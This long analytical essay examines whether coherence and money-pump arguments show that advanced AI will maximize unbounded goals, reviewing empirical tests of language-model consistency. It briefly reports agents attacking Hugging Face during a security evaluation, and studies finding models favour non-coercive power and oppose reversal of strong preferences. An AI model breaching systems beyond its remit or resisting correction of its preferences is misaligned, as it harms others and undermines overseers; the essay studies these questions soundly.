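We can get better evidence by changing an agent's situation. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner usually goes down the hall to its charger. If we block the hall, it goes through the kitchen, and if we move the charger upstairs, it finds the lift. The twitching robot would keep twitching despite these changes, but the simplest explanation of the vacuum cleaner's behavior is that it tends to bring about one outcome, reaching its charger, by whatever route is open.

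The same method can show what the polite guest cares about, since her choices from the two plates fit both accounts. If she cared only about which slice she ate, she would pay to keep the large slice in the kitchen, but if she cares about leaving a larger slice for someone else, she might pay to have it brought out.

Formally, Shah's function also fits all of this behaviour, because it covers every history that might occur. It needs separate entries for the blocked hall, the missing charger and everything else we might try. Shah agrees that expected utility is informative once we know how a system would behave in other circumstances. But we have to study the system to find this out, because we can't deduce it from the fact that the system is intelligent.

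### Training on outcomes

Yudkowsky has recently argued that training supplies the missing premise. Developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning in environments that score later results. A path that circles back and wastes resources scores lower, so training discourages it. A utility function that placed enormous value on circular trades would make those trades coherent, but an agent with that function would do badly in training. Yudkowsky thinks natural selection gave most animals fairly consistent desires for the same reason.

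He also cites a July 2026 break-in, in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. He thinks agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to carry out the attack.

A critic in the same discussion accepts most of this but distinguishes the coherence argument, that agents that care about results will act like expected-utility maximizers, from the forecast that developers will keep rewarding results and so will produce agents that care about them. He finds the forecast entirely reasonable. He expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but thinks this assumption is the one people should be debating.

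His example is a class of teenagers playing a pretend stock market. They don't care how much pretend money they finish with, and just want the prices to show funny numbers. A serious trader would find easy profits everywhere, but the teenagers wouldn't mind. Another participant replies that the teenagers would soon run out of pretend money, and that serious traders would then set the prices. This reply gives a good reason to expect coherent prices, but it doesn't show that the teenagers came to care about money.

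Whether developers will continue to reward mainly results depends partly on cost. A trading firm knows its profit at the end of each day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal, so it is cheaper to train a system on profits than on lawful conduct. But developers could use a method called MONA, which rewards an agent for its immediate results and for an overseer's approval of each action, and leaves out later rewards. They could also train a model to copy a successful agent except where that agent breaks a rule.

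The argument from training is the best support for the premise because it concerns the process that produces learned goals. It applies mainly to the outcomes that developers score, which are often small. For example, a coding agent may get a reward when a program passes a set of tests at the end of a task. An agent that came to care only about this result would fully satisfy the premise.

### Tests within a single role

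Before measuring coherence, researchers have to decide which differences between outcomes count. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes tests for language models based on representation theorems. Researchers generate choice problems, record the model's answers, and calculate how far those answers are from fitting any utility function or any set of probabilities. They don't need to know the right answers because they check only whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. Developers could also use this distance as a penalty in training.

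One of the tests gives a model a budget and asks it to buy goods at various prices. Suppose the model has £10 to spend on rice and beans on each of two days.

| Day | Price of rice | Price of beans | What the model buys | Cost that day of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 rice, 4 beans | £8 |
| 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 rice, 2 beans | £8 |

On day 1, the model could have bought day 2's basket and had £2 left, so its choice reveals a preference for day 1's basket. On day 2, its choice reveals the opposite preference. If more food is always better, no utility function over baskets fits both choices. Researchers can measure the inconsistency by how far they would have to shrink the budgets to remove the contradiction. Here they would have to multiply the budgets by 0.8, which gives a penalty of 0.2.

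The model fails only because the test treats two rice and four beans as the same outcome on both days. If "beans when beans are expensive" were a different outcome from "beans when beans are cheap", it would pass. The test can find inconsistencies because it describes outcomes coarsely.

Andrews counts it as a violation if a model contradicts itself when the same problem is reworded. But he fixes one role for each batch of questions, because it is not clear that a model's answers should agree across roles. He also cites Wen's 2025 finding that assigning a specialist role can itself make a model's choices less consistent. The language model that plays the pension adviser and the hedge-fund manager could therefore pass Andrews's test if it were consistent within each role, even while the broker kept collecting fees from the client.

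The same issue arises in a test of choices under uncertainty, in which a model divides its money between claims that pay out in different states of the world. The basic version assumes that £100 is worth the same in every state. A farmer who expects to need more money in a drought might fail this version without being irrational. Andrews points out that a more general version lets utility depend on the state.

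He also stresses that coherence does not restrict which objective explains a model's behaviour. A model with terrible goals and absurd beliefs could pass every test, so he wants developers to use these tests alongside other evaluation and training methods.

### What the premise says about the size of a goal

Suppose we grant that an advanced AI system will care only about outcomes. It will then have no preferences about its own conduct, so it will use whatever means work best. If the trading system from the earlier example cared only about its profits, it would have no reason to obey the law except where breaking it was likely to reduce those profits.

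But the premise doesn't make the goal any larger. An agent might care only about whether a certain table has an apple, a banana or a carrot on it at noon today, and prefer them in that order. It would be coherent, care only about outcomes, and refuse to pay for a circle of swaps. A second apple would have no value to it in itself.

Describing outcomes coarsely can limit utility. If an agent distinguishes only a finite number of outcomes, one of them has the highest utility, so its utility function is bounded. Its utility function can be unbounded only if it distinguishes infinitely many outcomes and values them without limit.

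If outcomes are whole histories, an observer can't tell from an agent's behaviour whether its utility function is bounded. A version of Shah's function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent follows its policy throughout and 0 to every other history. This function is bounded, and one like it exists even for a machine that spreads from star to star for as long as it can.

Tests like Andrews's leave the question open too, because they use a finite number of choices. Suppose a model passes a shopping test in which it could never afford more than 100 kilograms of rice. If its choices fit a utility function that keeps rising with the amount of rice, they also fit a version of that function that stops rising at 101 kilograms, because the model never had the chance to buy that much.

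Bales treats the size of an AI system's goals as a separate matter. In his example, a utility function gives a value of 1 to every chess game won, wherever and whenever it is played. He suggests someone might argue that advanced systems will have goals like this, but that would take a further argument.

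## Whether training and self-revision remove exploitable preferences

Even after we have settled which outcomes matter to an AI system, its preferences among them may be circular. A trader could exploit these preferences to take the system's money, but that loss alone would not change the system. Step 2 of the argument therefore requires a process that finds and removes exploitable preferences, whether training, self-revision or competition.

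### The force toward coherence

Grace argues that coherence arguments correspond to a real force of this kind, even though Shah showed that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. She says coherence can make some behaviour more likely even if it rules nothing out. She adds that an agent is not coherent just because an observer can describe its behaviour as coherent, since coherence also depends on which preferences and beliefs produce the behaviour.

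In her example, an assistant program offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership, which adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could say the program wanted this exact series of purchases. If it instead values gym access and money, but weighs them differently each time it compares them, then it is giving away money it also wants to keep, so it has a reason to correct its weights.

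Bales's notion of preference concerns only what an agent would choose, but this example relies on a different one. Grace defends it by comparing two couples in parked cars. The first couple is happy to sit and talk. The second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second couple to drive off once they settle the argument.

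Grace expects an agent that resolves such conflicts to end up much like it was before. If it used to treat a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue balls, it will probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It is much less likely to develop an unrelated desire, such as wanting to ride a dolphin. But it will waste less, and so be better at getting what it already wanted. Grace concludes that the force toward coherence is probably also a force toward goal-directed behaviour, and so at least weakly toward danger.

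Some odd preferences create no internal conflict. For example, an agent can coherently value a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. But if its owner has just refused to buy a red ball for $13, and the agent buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the owner has a reason to change the agent.

Grace does not claim to know how strong the force is. People still violate expected utility theory in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, though engineers might correct a machine much faster. She also doubts that an incoherent agent's own standards must make it want to reform. The agent that pays three pence to get its apple back dislikes being poorer, but it also regarded every swap as an improvement, so its preferences count both for and against the trades. A developer who has to cover the loss has a simpler reason to correct the agent.

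### The costs and benefits of repair

Bales considers three pressures on AI systems: people work to make them more capable, weaker systems lose out to stronger ones, and developers use AI to improve AI. He agrees that these pressures will probably make systems less exploitable but doubts they will remove every exploitable preference.

His first reason for doubt is that successful institutions have exploitable preferences. Suppose a company's board must choose among three plans, X, Y, and Z. From best to worst, Alice ranks them Z, X, Y; Bob ranks them X, Y, Z; and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote. Either the cycles do them little harm, or voting has benefits that make up for the harm.

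Exploitable preferences do an agent no harm unless something exploits them. To run a money pump, a trader has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods to offer. If an agent has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from them. Events could also lead an agent around a cycle without any trader, but that gives the agent reason to fix only the cycles that events are likely to trigger. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to look for weaknesses that nothing had yet exposed, but Bales argues that this search takes effort and may bring no benefit.

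This part of his case is weaker for some AI systems than for a company board. Bales notes that an adversary might get hold of a system's source code. Anyone can already download an open-weight language model and rehearse trades with it until they find a series that exploits it. If a company uses the same model to buy supplies, sellers can find out the model's preferences beforehand.

Even so, coherence protects an agent from only one kind of exploitation. An investor with perfectly coherent preferences can still lose a fortune to fraud, threats, or someone who understands the market better. A developer who wants to protect a trading system might therefore do better to teach it more about finance than to remove its last few preference cycles.

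Full coherence may also take too much computation. A system that distinguishes 50 independent yes-or-no facts about the world has 2⁵⁰ possible states to consider, or about a million billion. Even if the system only acts as if it calculated expected utilities, something inside it must still produce the right choices. The system can make the problem manageable by describing the world more coarsely, which loses detail, or by approximating the best choice, which leaves it less than fully coherent.

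Bales identifies another problem when an AI system designs its own successor. Suppose the system has the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. To make the successor coherent, it must remove at least one of them. Suppose it replaces the preference for C over A with a preference for A over C. The successor will then pay to swap C for A. But the original system prefers C to A, so by its standards the successor is paying to make things worse. This assumes that the original system cares about outcomes regardless of which system brings them about. Human developers usually have no attachment to a machine's cyclic preferences, so the problem applies mainly to self-revision.

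Bales still accepts a weaker claim, that exploitability pushes advanced AI systems toward approximate coherence, especially in situations they often meet, and even more so where someone is likely to exploit them. A purchasing system might become very consistent about the prices of office supplies. It would face much less pressure to have consistent preferences about distant galaxies, because nobody can offer to trade them.

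### Pseudo-agents

Partial coherence might also last. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) uses the term "pseudo-agents" for machines that push toward goals without being utility maximizers. Since exact maximization is intractable, every real agent, including every human, is a pseudo-agent to some extent.

She describes a range of machines that keep a room at 68 degrees. The simplest is an ordinary thermostat, and a better one might also open and close the windows. The most extreme one takes every worthwhile opportunity to control the temperature, even if that means paying for research or building a mining empire. All of these machines tend to bring about the same outcome, but only the last has a use for resources like a mine.

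Grace also imagines a household robot made from a huge number of if-then rules. It might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for a new way to tidy it. Unless one of its rules leads it to examine its own rules, it will never make itself more coherent. Its owner could still replace it with a better robot, but would have no reason to if the house was already tidy.

Buyers have reasons to want more agency, since a system that can plan for itself saves them work. But if a maximizer with a slightly wrong goal does a lot of damage, they also have a reason to choose a system that is less than a full maximizer. Grace points out that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. She expects the market to settle on an intermediate degree of agency, but one higher than is best for society, because other people bear some of the harm.

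Since Grace wrote, developers have moved toward more agentic AI systems and now train them to carry out long tasks. This makes her picture of an economy of mostly passive tools less likely. The change does not show how close to a maximizer a system must be before it becomes dangerous, which Grace treats as an open empirical question.

### Repairing a cycle

An agent that does revise itself may not succeed at the first attempt. Grace gives the example of an agent with these preferences:

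apples ≻ bananas ∼ oranges ≻ pears ≻ apples

Suppose an agent starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap for any fruit it prefers, and accepts free swaps between fruits it likes equally. It pays to swap the apple for a pear and the pear for an orange, makes a free swap of the orange for a banana, and then pays to get an apple back, which leaves it with the fruit it started with and three pence less.

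The agent notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it tries to fix this by valuing them equally. This saves it a penny because the swap from pear to orange is now free, but the cycle remains, and the agent still pays for the pear at the start and the apple at the end.

Several other changes would have worked. In the table, a higher utility means a better fruit.

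| Change | Loss per circuit | Apple | Banana | Orange | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3p | No utilities fit | – | – | – |
| Value oranges and pears equally | 2p | No utilities fit | – | – | – |
| Prefer apples to pears | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Prefer pears to oranges | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Prefer oranges to bananas | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Value all four equally | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Preferring oranges to bananas is the least disruptive of these repairs because it keeps all three of the agent's strict preferences and gives up only an indifference. Grace suspects that failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, but says she does not know. An agent could also make several failed repairs before finding one that works.

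None of the successful repairs makes the agent want more than it did before. They all rank the same four fruits, so an agent that cared only about the next piece of fruit it ate still cares only about that. If the repaired agent values all four equally, it wants less than before, because it no longer has a reason to swap one for another. The contracts between subagents likewise set exchange rates between things the subagents already wanted.

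A repair can still affect how much the agent does. If it already wanted as many oranges as possible, it could now use the pennies it saves to buy more. Its desire had no limit before the repair, but becoming coherent helps it act on that desire more effectively.

### Value systematization

An agent could also end the cycle by adopting a general principle, such as that sweeter things are always better. This principle ranks all four fruits, but it also applies to mangoes and honey, and it could give the agent a reason to value sugar factories. An agent that began with preferences about four kinds of fruit might end up wanting as much sweetness as possible, wherever it could be produced.

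The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this kind of change value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. People sometimes reason this way about ethics. Someone who cares about the suffering of their family, their neighbours and their dog may decide that suffering itself is what matters. They then have a reason to care about people on other continents and animals they will never meet.

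A preference for simple values is the best reason to expect goals to grow in scope. An agent might prefer a simple principle to a long list of separate values because the principle still gives guidance in situations the list's author did not foresee. Limits also make a goal more complex. "Win chess games" is simpler than "win chess games in this room before midnight", so an agent that prefers simple values may drop the room and the deadline.

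But the growth comes from simplicity and has nothing to do with exploitability. A trader already can't exploit an agent that ranks apples first, bananas and oranges second, and pears last, so the principle about sweetness gives no extra protection. A money pump might prompt the agent to reflect on its values, but it gives the agent no reason to choose the broad principle over the short list.

The agent also has a reason to resist the broad principle, because it may override the agent's existing preferences. If apples are sweeter than pears, the agent must give up its preference for pears over apples, and it might also have to prefer a spoonful of sugar to any fruit. By its old standards, this could be much worse than a small repair, just as Bales's successor made choices that its maker disliked. How far an agent will systematize its values depends on how much it cares about simplicity compared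 with those values.

### Testing preferences

In an early test of a language model's consistency, in 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to spend in four kinds of task, involving risk, time, food and sharing with others. Andrews reports that the model's average score was above 0.997, on the same measure that gave 0.8 in the earlier rice and beans example and gives 1 for a perfectly consistent buyer. But each task had only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, which gave the model few chances to contradict itself, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

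In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak and colleagues tested several families of models on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, scoring them by the share of decisions that satisfied the axioms. Some questions gave the model a clear goal, while others left it to form its own preferences. Models of all families and sizes did consistently better when they could produce reasoning tokens, the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering. The researchers concluded that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality.

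They also tried to induce emotions in a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, through the prompt or by altering its internal activity. Both methods lowered its axiom score slightly but changed its preferences much more. Without an induced emotion, the model almost always took a gamble when its expected value was higher than the guaranteed amount. When a prompt induced fear, it almost never gambled. An agent can therefore be fairly consistent within one mood and still have different preferences in another.

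Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, in *Dutch books and money pumps* (2025), showed that incoherent probabilities and cyclic preferences in language models are directly exploitable by constructing bets and series of trades that take money from the models. They also corrected the models' outputs after generation, which a developer could do to protect a system from traders without retraining it.

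In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious claims about coherence. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of these, and swapped the order of the options to check for bias. They fitted a utility function to each model's choices and tested whether it predicted choices they had left out of the fit.

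The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. The value these models put on a lottery was also closer to the average value of its outcomes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also report that larger models have more complete preferences, but they measured completeness by how decisively the models chose. The models had to answer "A" or "B", with no option to mark the two as incomparable. Only something like the sweetening test could have revealed a preferential gap.

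In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used small improvements for a related purpose. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, repeating each comparison 20 times. If a model prefers one version of an outcome to an alternative, it should not switch to the alternative when the outcome gets better.

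A model passed one of these tests if it never became less likely to choose the outcome as the outcome improved across seven versions. The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5%. This standard is demanding because one reversal in six steps is a failure. If reversals were independent and equally likely at each step, that pass rate would mean about one reversal every twelve steps. The models nearly always ranked the seven versions correctly when comparing them directly, so they had not misunderstood which version was better.

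Reasoning usually helped, as the pass rates show:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest this may be because developers train small models to imitate larger ones, which might make the small models more consistent.

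A model passes the test even if its choices never change, so one that always picks the alternative gets a perfect score. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices also changed unusually little as the outcomes improved, which may partly explain the score.

These results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. Three outcomes picked at random from 500 often differ greatly in value, so a model can rank them easily. Ajayi and colleagues compared versions that differed only slightly, where a small inconsistency can reverse a choice. Large models therefore seem to have a fairly stable broad ranking with many contradictions among similar options, each of which is a possible money pump.

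### Whether training is responsible

Comparing models before and after a particular kind of training is more useful for learning what makes a model coherent than comparing large models with small ones. Large and small models differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause.

The best evidence for step 2 comes from forecasting. In *Scaling open-ended reasoning to predict the future* (2025), Chandak and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on the outcomes of real events. Andrews reports that this made the model's forecasts more consistent with one another on a separate test. The training did not reward consistency. This is the mechanism Bales describes, in which developers train for competence and also remove some inconsistency. However, the test covered the model's beliefs, not its preferences.

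Other training may add exploitable preferences. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) covers ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They generally had transitive preferences, and the only violations were in the Chat and Instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to act as assistants. In Wen's study, some specialist roles, including economist and biotechnology expert, also made purchases less consistent.

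Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much inconsistency remains in the beliefs of more recent models. They showed 15 models the past returns of various shares and asked for the probabilities of 14 related events on the next trading day. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that the return would fall in one range, a 38.33% chance that it would fall in the next, and an 81.67% chance that it would fall in either. The first two figures add up to only 78.33%. A trader who staked equal amounts on each of the two ranges and against the combined range would make about 1.1p for every £1 staked in total, whatever the share did.

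The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2% of the total stake for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. This fits the idea that training for accuracy improves consistency, although some other difference between the models might explain both.

The profit depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, it almost vanished when a single prompt contained all 14 questions. It rose when the prompt included an irrelevant remark, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning. The model could evidently make its answers consistent when it received the questions together, but it did not do so across separate conversations.

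In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that some inconsistency across conversations is unavoidable. A language model calculates which words are likely to come next. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether A is true, 0.4 for B, and 0.8 for "A or B". If it always gives the most likely answer, it will deny A, deny B, and affirm that one of them is true. He argues that the same problem gives a model cyclic preferences, because picking the most likely description of an action is different from picking the action with the highest expected value. He allows that a model might avoid this within a single conversation, where it can see its earlier answers.

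Goldstein's argument assumes the model is uncertain which answer is right, so it may not apply to a model that is nearly certain of its choices. Training can remove much of this uncertainty. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases, and the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested usually chose the same option almost every time. But these models' choices were still inconsistent with one another, so random variation in their answers can't be the main cause of the inconsistency.

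A company that uses thousands of copies of a model would still have reason to worry about inconsistency between conversations. A trader could make each offer to a different copy, which would have no record of what the others had accepted. The company could reduce the risk by giving all the copies a shared record of their trades.

Self-revision is harder to test, but Mazeika and colleagues asked models how they valued futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences. The researchers stress that this does not show that current models resist attempts to change them. If a system did act on such an attitude, it might choose a repair that changed a weak preference over one that reversed a strong one. That is a reason to expect small repairs, which do not change the scope of a goal.

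### Whether smarter systems are less coherent

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein conjectured that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour becomes less coherent and harder to explain by a single goal. He asked one group of people to rank AI models, animals, well-known people and organizations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. The second group generally gave lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent.

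These rankings are only impressions. We know much more about the conflicting aims of a famous person than about those of an ant, which could make the ant look more single-minded than it is. But psychologists have also found, as Bales mentions, that many animals come closer than people to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory. One explanation is that a more intelligent agent notices more differences between situations and forms more complicated preferences, which are harder to keep consistent.

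In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tested the idea on language models. They gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into bias, which comes from making the same mistake consistently, and variance, which comes from giving different answers on different attempts. They defined incoherence as variance's share of the total error, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0 and one whose mistakes are all inconsistent scores 1.

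Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were about as coherent or less so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The networks seemed to learn the right goal before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

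A model's incoherence score, the share of its error that comes from variance, can rise without the model becoming more erratic. Suppose a small model has 6 units of error from bias and 4 from variance, while a large model has 1 from bias and 3 from variance. The large model is more accurate and less variable, but its incoherence score is 0.75, compared with 0.4 for the small model.

This kind of incoherence also differs from the kind that money pumps exploit. An agent that always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has no variance, yet a trader can exploit it every time. Erratic behavior can also come from an agent with a coherent goal if the task is hard. The experiments therefore do not refute step 2, but they do count against the expectation that a more capable system will pursue one goal steadily through a long task. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts reduced variance,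 but an agent acting in the world often can't undo one attempt and make another.

### What the tests measured

None of these experiments measured the scope of a model's goals. A consistency test can show that a model's choices fit some utility function, but that function might concern one spreadsheet or the whole galaxy.

Mazeika and colleagues came closest when they studied how models value the future. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to sixty months. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Larger models fitted this curve better, and the researchers concluded that these models put considerable weight on the future. But the longest delay was five years, and a model could put weight on money over that period without putting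 any on the next million years.

They also scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI system, and compared these scores with the models' utilities. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave them power without coercion, and this preference did not change with model size. Larger models were more opposed to coercive power. These results show which kinds of power the models favoured, but not whether any amount of power would have been enough.

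Two of the studies estimated how utility changes with quantity. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B valued money almost in proportion to the amount. When they made the model fearful, each extra dollar added less utility. Mazeika and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve often fitted how models valued different quantities of the same good. On that curve, each doubling of the quantity adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no upper limit. But the researchers chose the shape of the curve before they fitted it. As in the earlier rice example, a curve that levels off beyond the tested range would fit the same choices equally well.

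## Bounded and unbounded utility functions

People confuse three properties when they call a goal "unbounded". The utility function may have no upper limit. The goal may be insatiable, so that more is always better however much the agent has. Or the goal may have a wide scope. Money pumps with finitely many possible results don't favour any of these. Pumps with infinitely many possible results count against utility functions with no upper limit, which is the opposite of what step 4 of the argument requires.

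### Three ways to value paperclips

Suppose an agent cares only about n, the number of paperclips that will ever exist. It might have any of these utility functions:

- linear: u(n) = n
- tapering: u(n) = 1 − 2⁻ⁿ
- capped: u(n) = min(n, 10), which rises with n up to 10 and then stays there

| Paperclips | Linear | Tapering | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 2 |
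| 10 | 10 | 0.9990 | 10 |
| 11 | 11 | 0.9995 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Just under 1 | 10 |

The linear function is unbounded. The tapering function is bounded because it never reaches 1, but the agent always wants another paperclip, since each one closes half the remaining gap. The capped function is also bounded, and the agent wants no more paperclips once it has ten.

All three functions have a wide scope, since they count paperclips anywhere and at any time. Counting only the paperclips on one desk tonight would narrow the scope without changing the formulas. A function's scope also doesn't determine whether it has an upper limit. An agent whose utility is the number of pounds in one bank account at noon today has an unbounded utility function and a very narrow goal. An agent that gets utility 1 if nobody ever makes a paperclip, and 0 otherwise, has a bounded function and a goal that covers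 all of space and time.

An agent that maximizes the expected value of any of the three paperclip functions satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, as long as each lottery has finitely many outcomes.

The linear and tapering agents also agree about every choice between sure things, because both always prefer more paperclips to fewer. They disagree only about risk. Suppose each has three paperclips and can stake one on a fair coin flip that will leave it with either two or a trillion. The linear agent accepts. For the tapering agent, keeping three is worth 0.875, while the bet is worth ½ × 0.75 plus slightly less than ½ × 1, or slightly less than 0.875. It refuses, and would still refuse if the prize were larger. Agents with other bounded functions are less cautious, but an observer could not tell whether an agent's utility had a limit without seeing it take or refuse a risk.

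Finite money pumps don't distinguish between these agents either. Each ranks plans by expected utility, so none will follow a plan if another available plan is sure to give it more utility. If the capped agent has fifteen paperclips, it might let someone destroy five for nothing, but it loses nothing by its own standards because it doesn't care about those five. To avoid finite money pumps, an agent needs preferences that are consistent with each other, and it can have them whether it wants ten paperclips or as many as possible.

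### The St Petersburg pump

The best-known lottery with infinitely many outcomes is the St Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713, according to the encyclopedia entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n flips, the player wins 2ⁿ, here in paperclips. The probability of that prize is 2⁻ⁿ, so for the linear agent:

EU = ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

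This sum grows without limit. Consider a shortened game that pays nothing if heads has not come up within n flips. It is worth exactly n paperclips. The full game never pays less and sometimes pays more, so it is worth more than n paperclips, whatever n is. Every prize it can pay is finite, so the agent prefers a ticket for the game to any prize it could win with it, as Russell and Isaacs (2020) explain in *Infinite Prospects*.

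Russell and Isaacs build a money pump from this. Suppose the linear agent has a ticket, A, and some spare paperclips. A trader has another ticket, B, for a separate game with its own coin. The trader offers to go away for 50 paperclips. If the agent refuses, the trader will play out game A, show the agent what it has won, and offer B in exchange for that prize plus 100 paperclips. The table works backwards from the last offer.

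| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second: B for A's prize and 100 paperclips | B, minus 100 | A's prize | Accepts, whatever the prize is |
| First: pay 50 to end the trading | A, minus 50 | B minus 100, by the second offer | Pays, since A and B are equally good beforehand |

For instance, if A pays 16 paperclips, the agent gives up those 16 and another 100 for B, because even a version of B that stops after 117 flips is worth 117. But before anyone flips a coin, A and B offer the same chances of the same prizes, so the agent prefers A to B minus 100. It therefore pays 50 paperclips to prevent the swap it foresees making. If it had refused both offers, it would have been 50 paperclips better off however the coins landed.

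The agent has paid to avoid free information. Russell and Isaacs add that it would also reject good advice. A friend who had secretly seen A's result would tell the agent to swap, whatever the result was, and the agent would now prefer not to listen.

The pump fails if the prizes stop growing. Suppose the game never pays more than 2⁴⁰ paperclips, which is about 1.1 trillion. A ticket is then worth 41 paperclips, because the first forty terms of the sum contribute 1 each and the chance of no heads in forty tosses contributes another 1. The agent will not give up even the smallest prize plus 100 paperclips for a ticket worth 41. It can therefore refuse the first offer without later making that trade.

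Lowering the price does not make the pump work. If the trader asks for A's prize and only 1 paperclip, the agent will swap prizes of 32 or less and keep anything larger. This gives it 74.75 paperclips on average, compared with 41 if it never sees the result, so it has no reason to pay the trader to go away.

Limiting the agent's utility has the same effect as limiting the prizes. An agent with u(n) = min(n, 2⁴⁰) also values the original, unlimited game at 41. The tapering agent avoids the pump too. If it has no other paperclips, the ticket's expected utility is about 0.859 and three paperclips have a utility of 0.875, so it would swap the ticket for three paperclips. Yet it always prefers more paperclips, just as the linear agent does. The pump is therefore an objection to unbounded utility, not to always wanting more.

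### The principle behind the pump

The linear agent would prefer B if it learned A's result, whatever that result was, and would prefer A if it learned B's. Russell and Isaacs propose the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which forbids this combination. The principle applies to any division of the possibilities into separate cases, even infinitely many, that each have a positive probability. If the agent would consider B at least as good as A in every case, it must consider B at least as good overall. If it would also strictly prefer B in some case, it must strictly prefer B overall.

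The principle requires the agent to prefer B to A when we divide the possibilities by A's result, and A to B when we divide them by B's result. No agent can have both preferences, so the linear agent violates the principle.

When limited to finitely many cases, this principle is the sure-thing principle of the statistician Leonard Savage, which plays the same part in his theory as independence does in von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Russell and Isaacs argue that anyone persuaded by the usual arguments for the finite principle should accept the infinite one too. Their pump closely resembles the lottery-ticket pump that Gustafsson uses to argue for independence, in which the agent also pays a trader to prevent a swap it expects to make. Someone who rejects that kind of argument altogether can reject both principles.

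Savage's theory implies that utility is bounded. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, traces this result to Savage's axiom P7, which requires the value of a lottery to lie between the values of its possible outcomes. The linear agent violates P7 because it values a St Petersburg ticket above every one of the ticket's possible outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory puts no limit on the utility of outcomes, but it avoids the problem because it includes no single lottery with unboundedly good prizes. One attempt to loosen Savage's theory, *Utility need not be bounded*, presents axioms that allow unbounded utility and still let probabilities and utilities be derived by his method.

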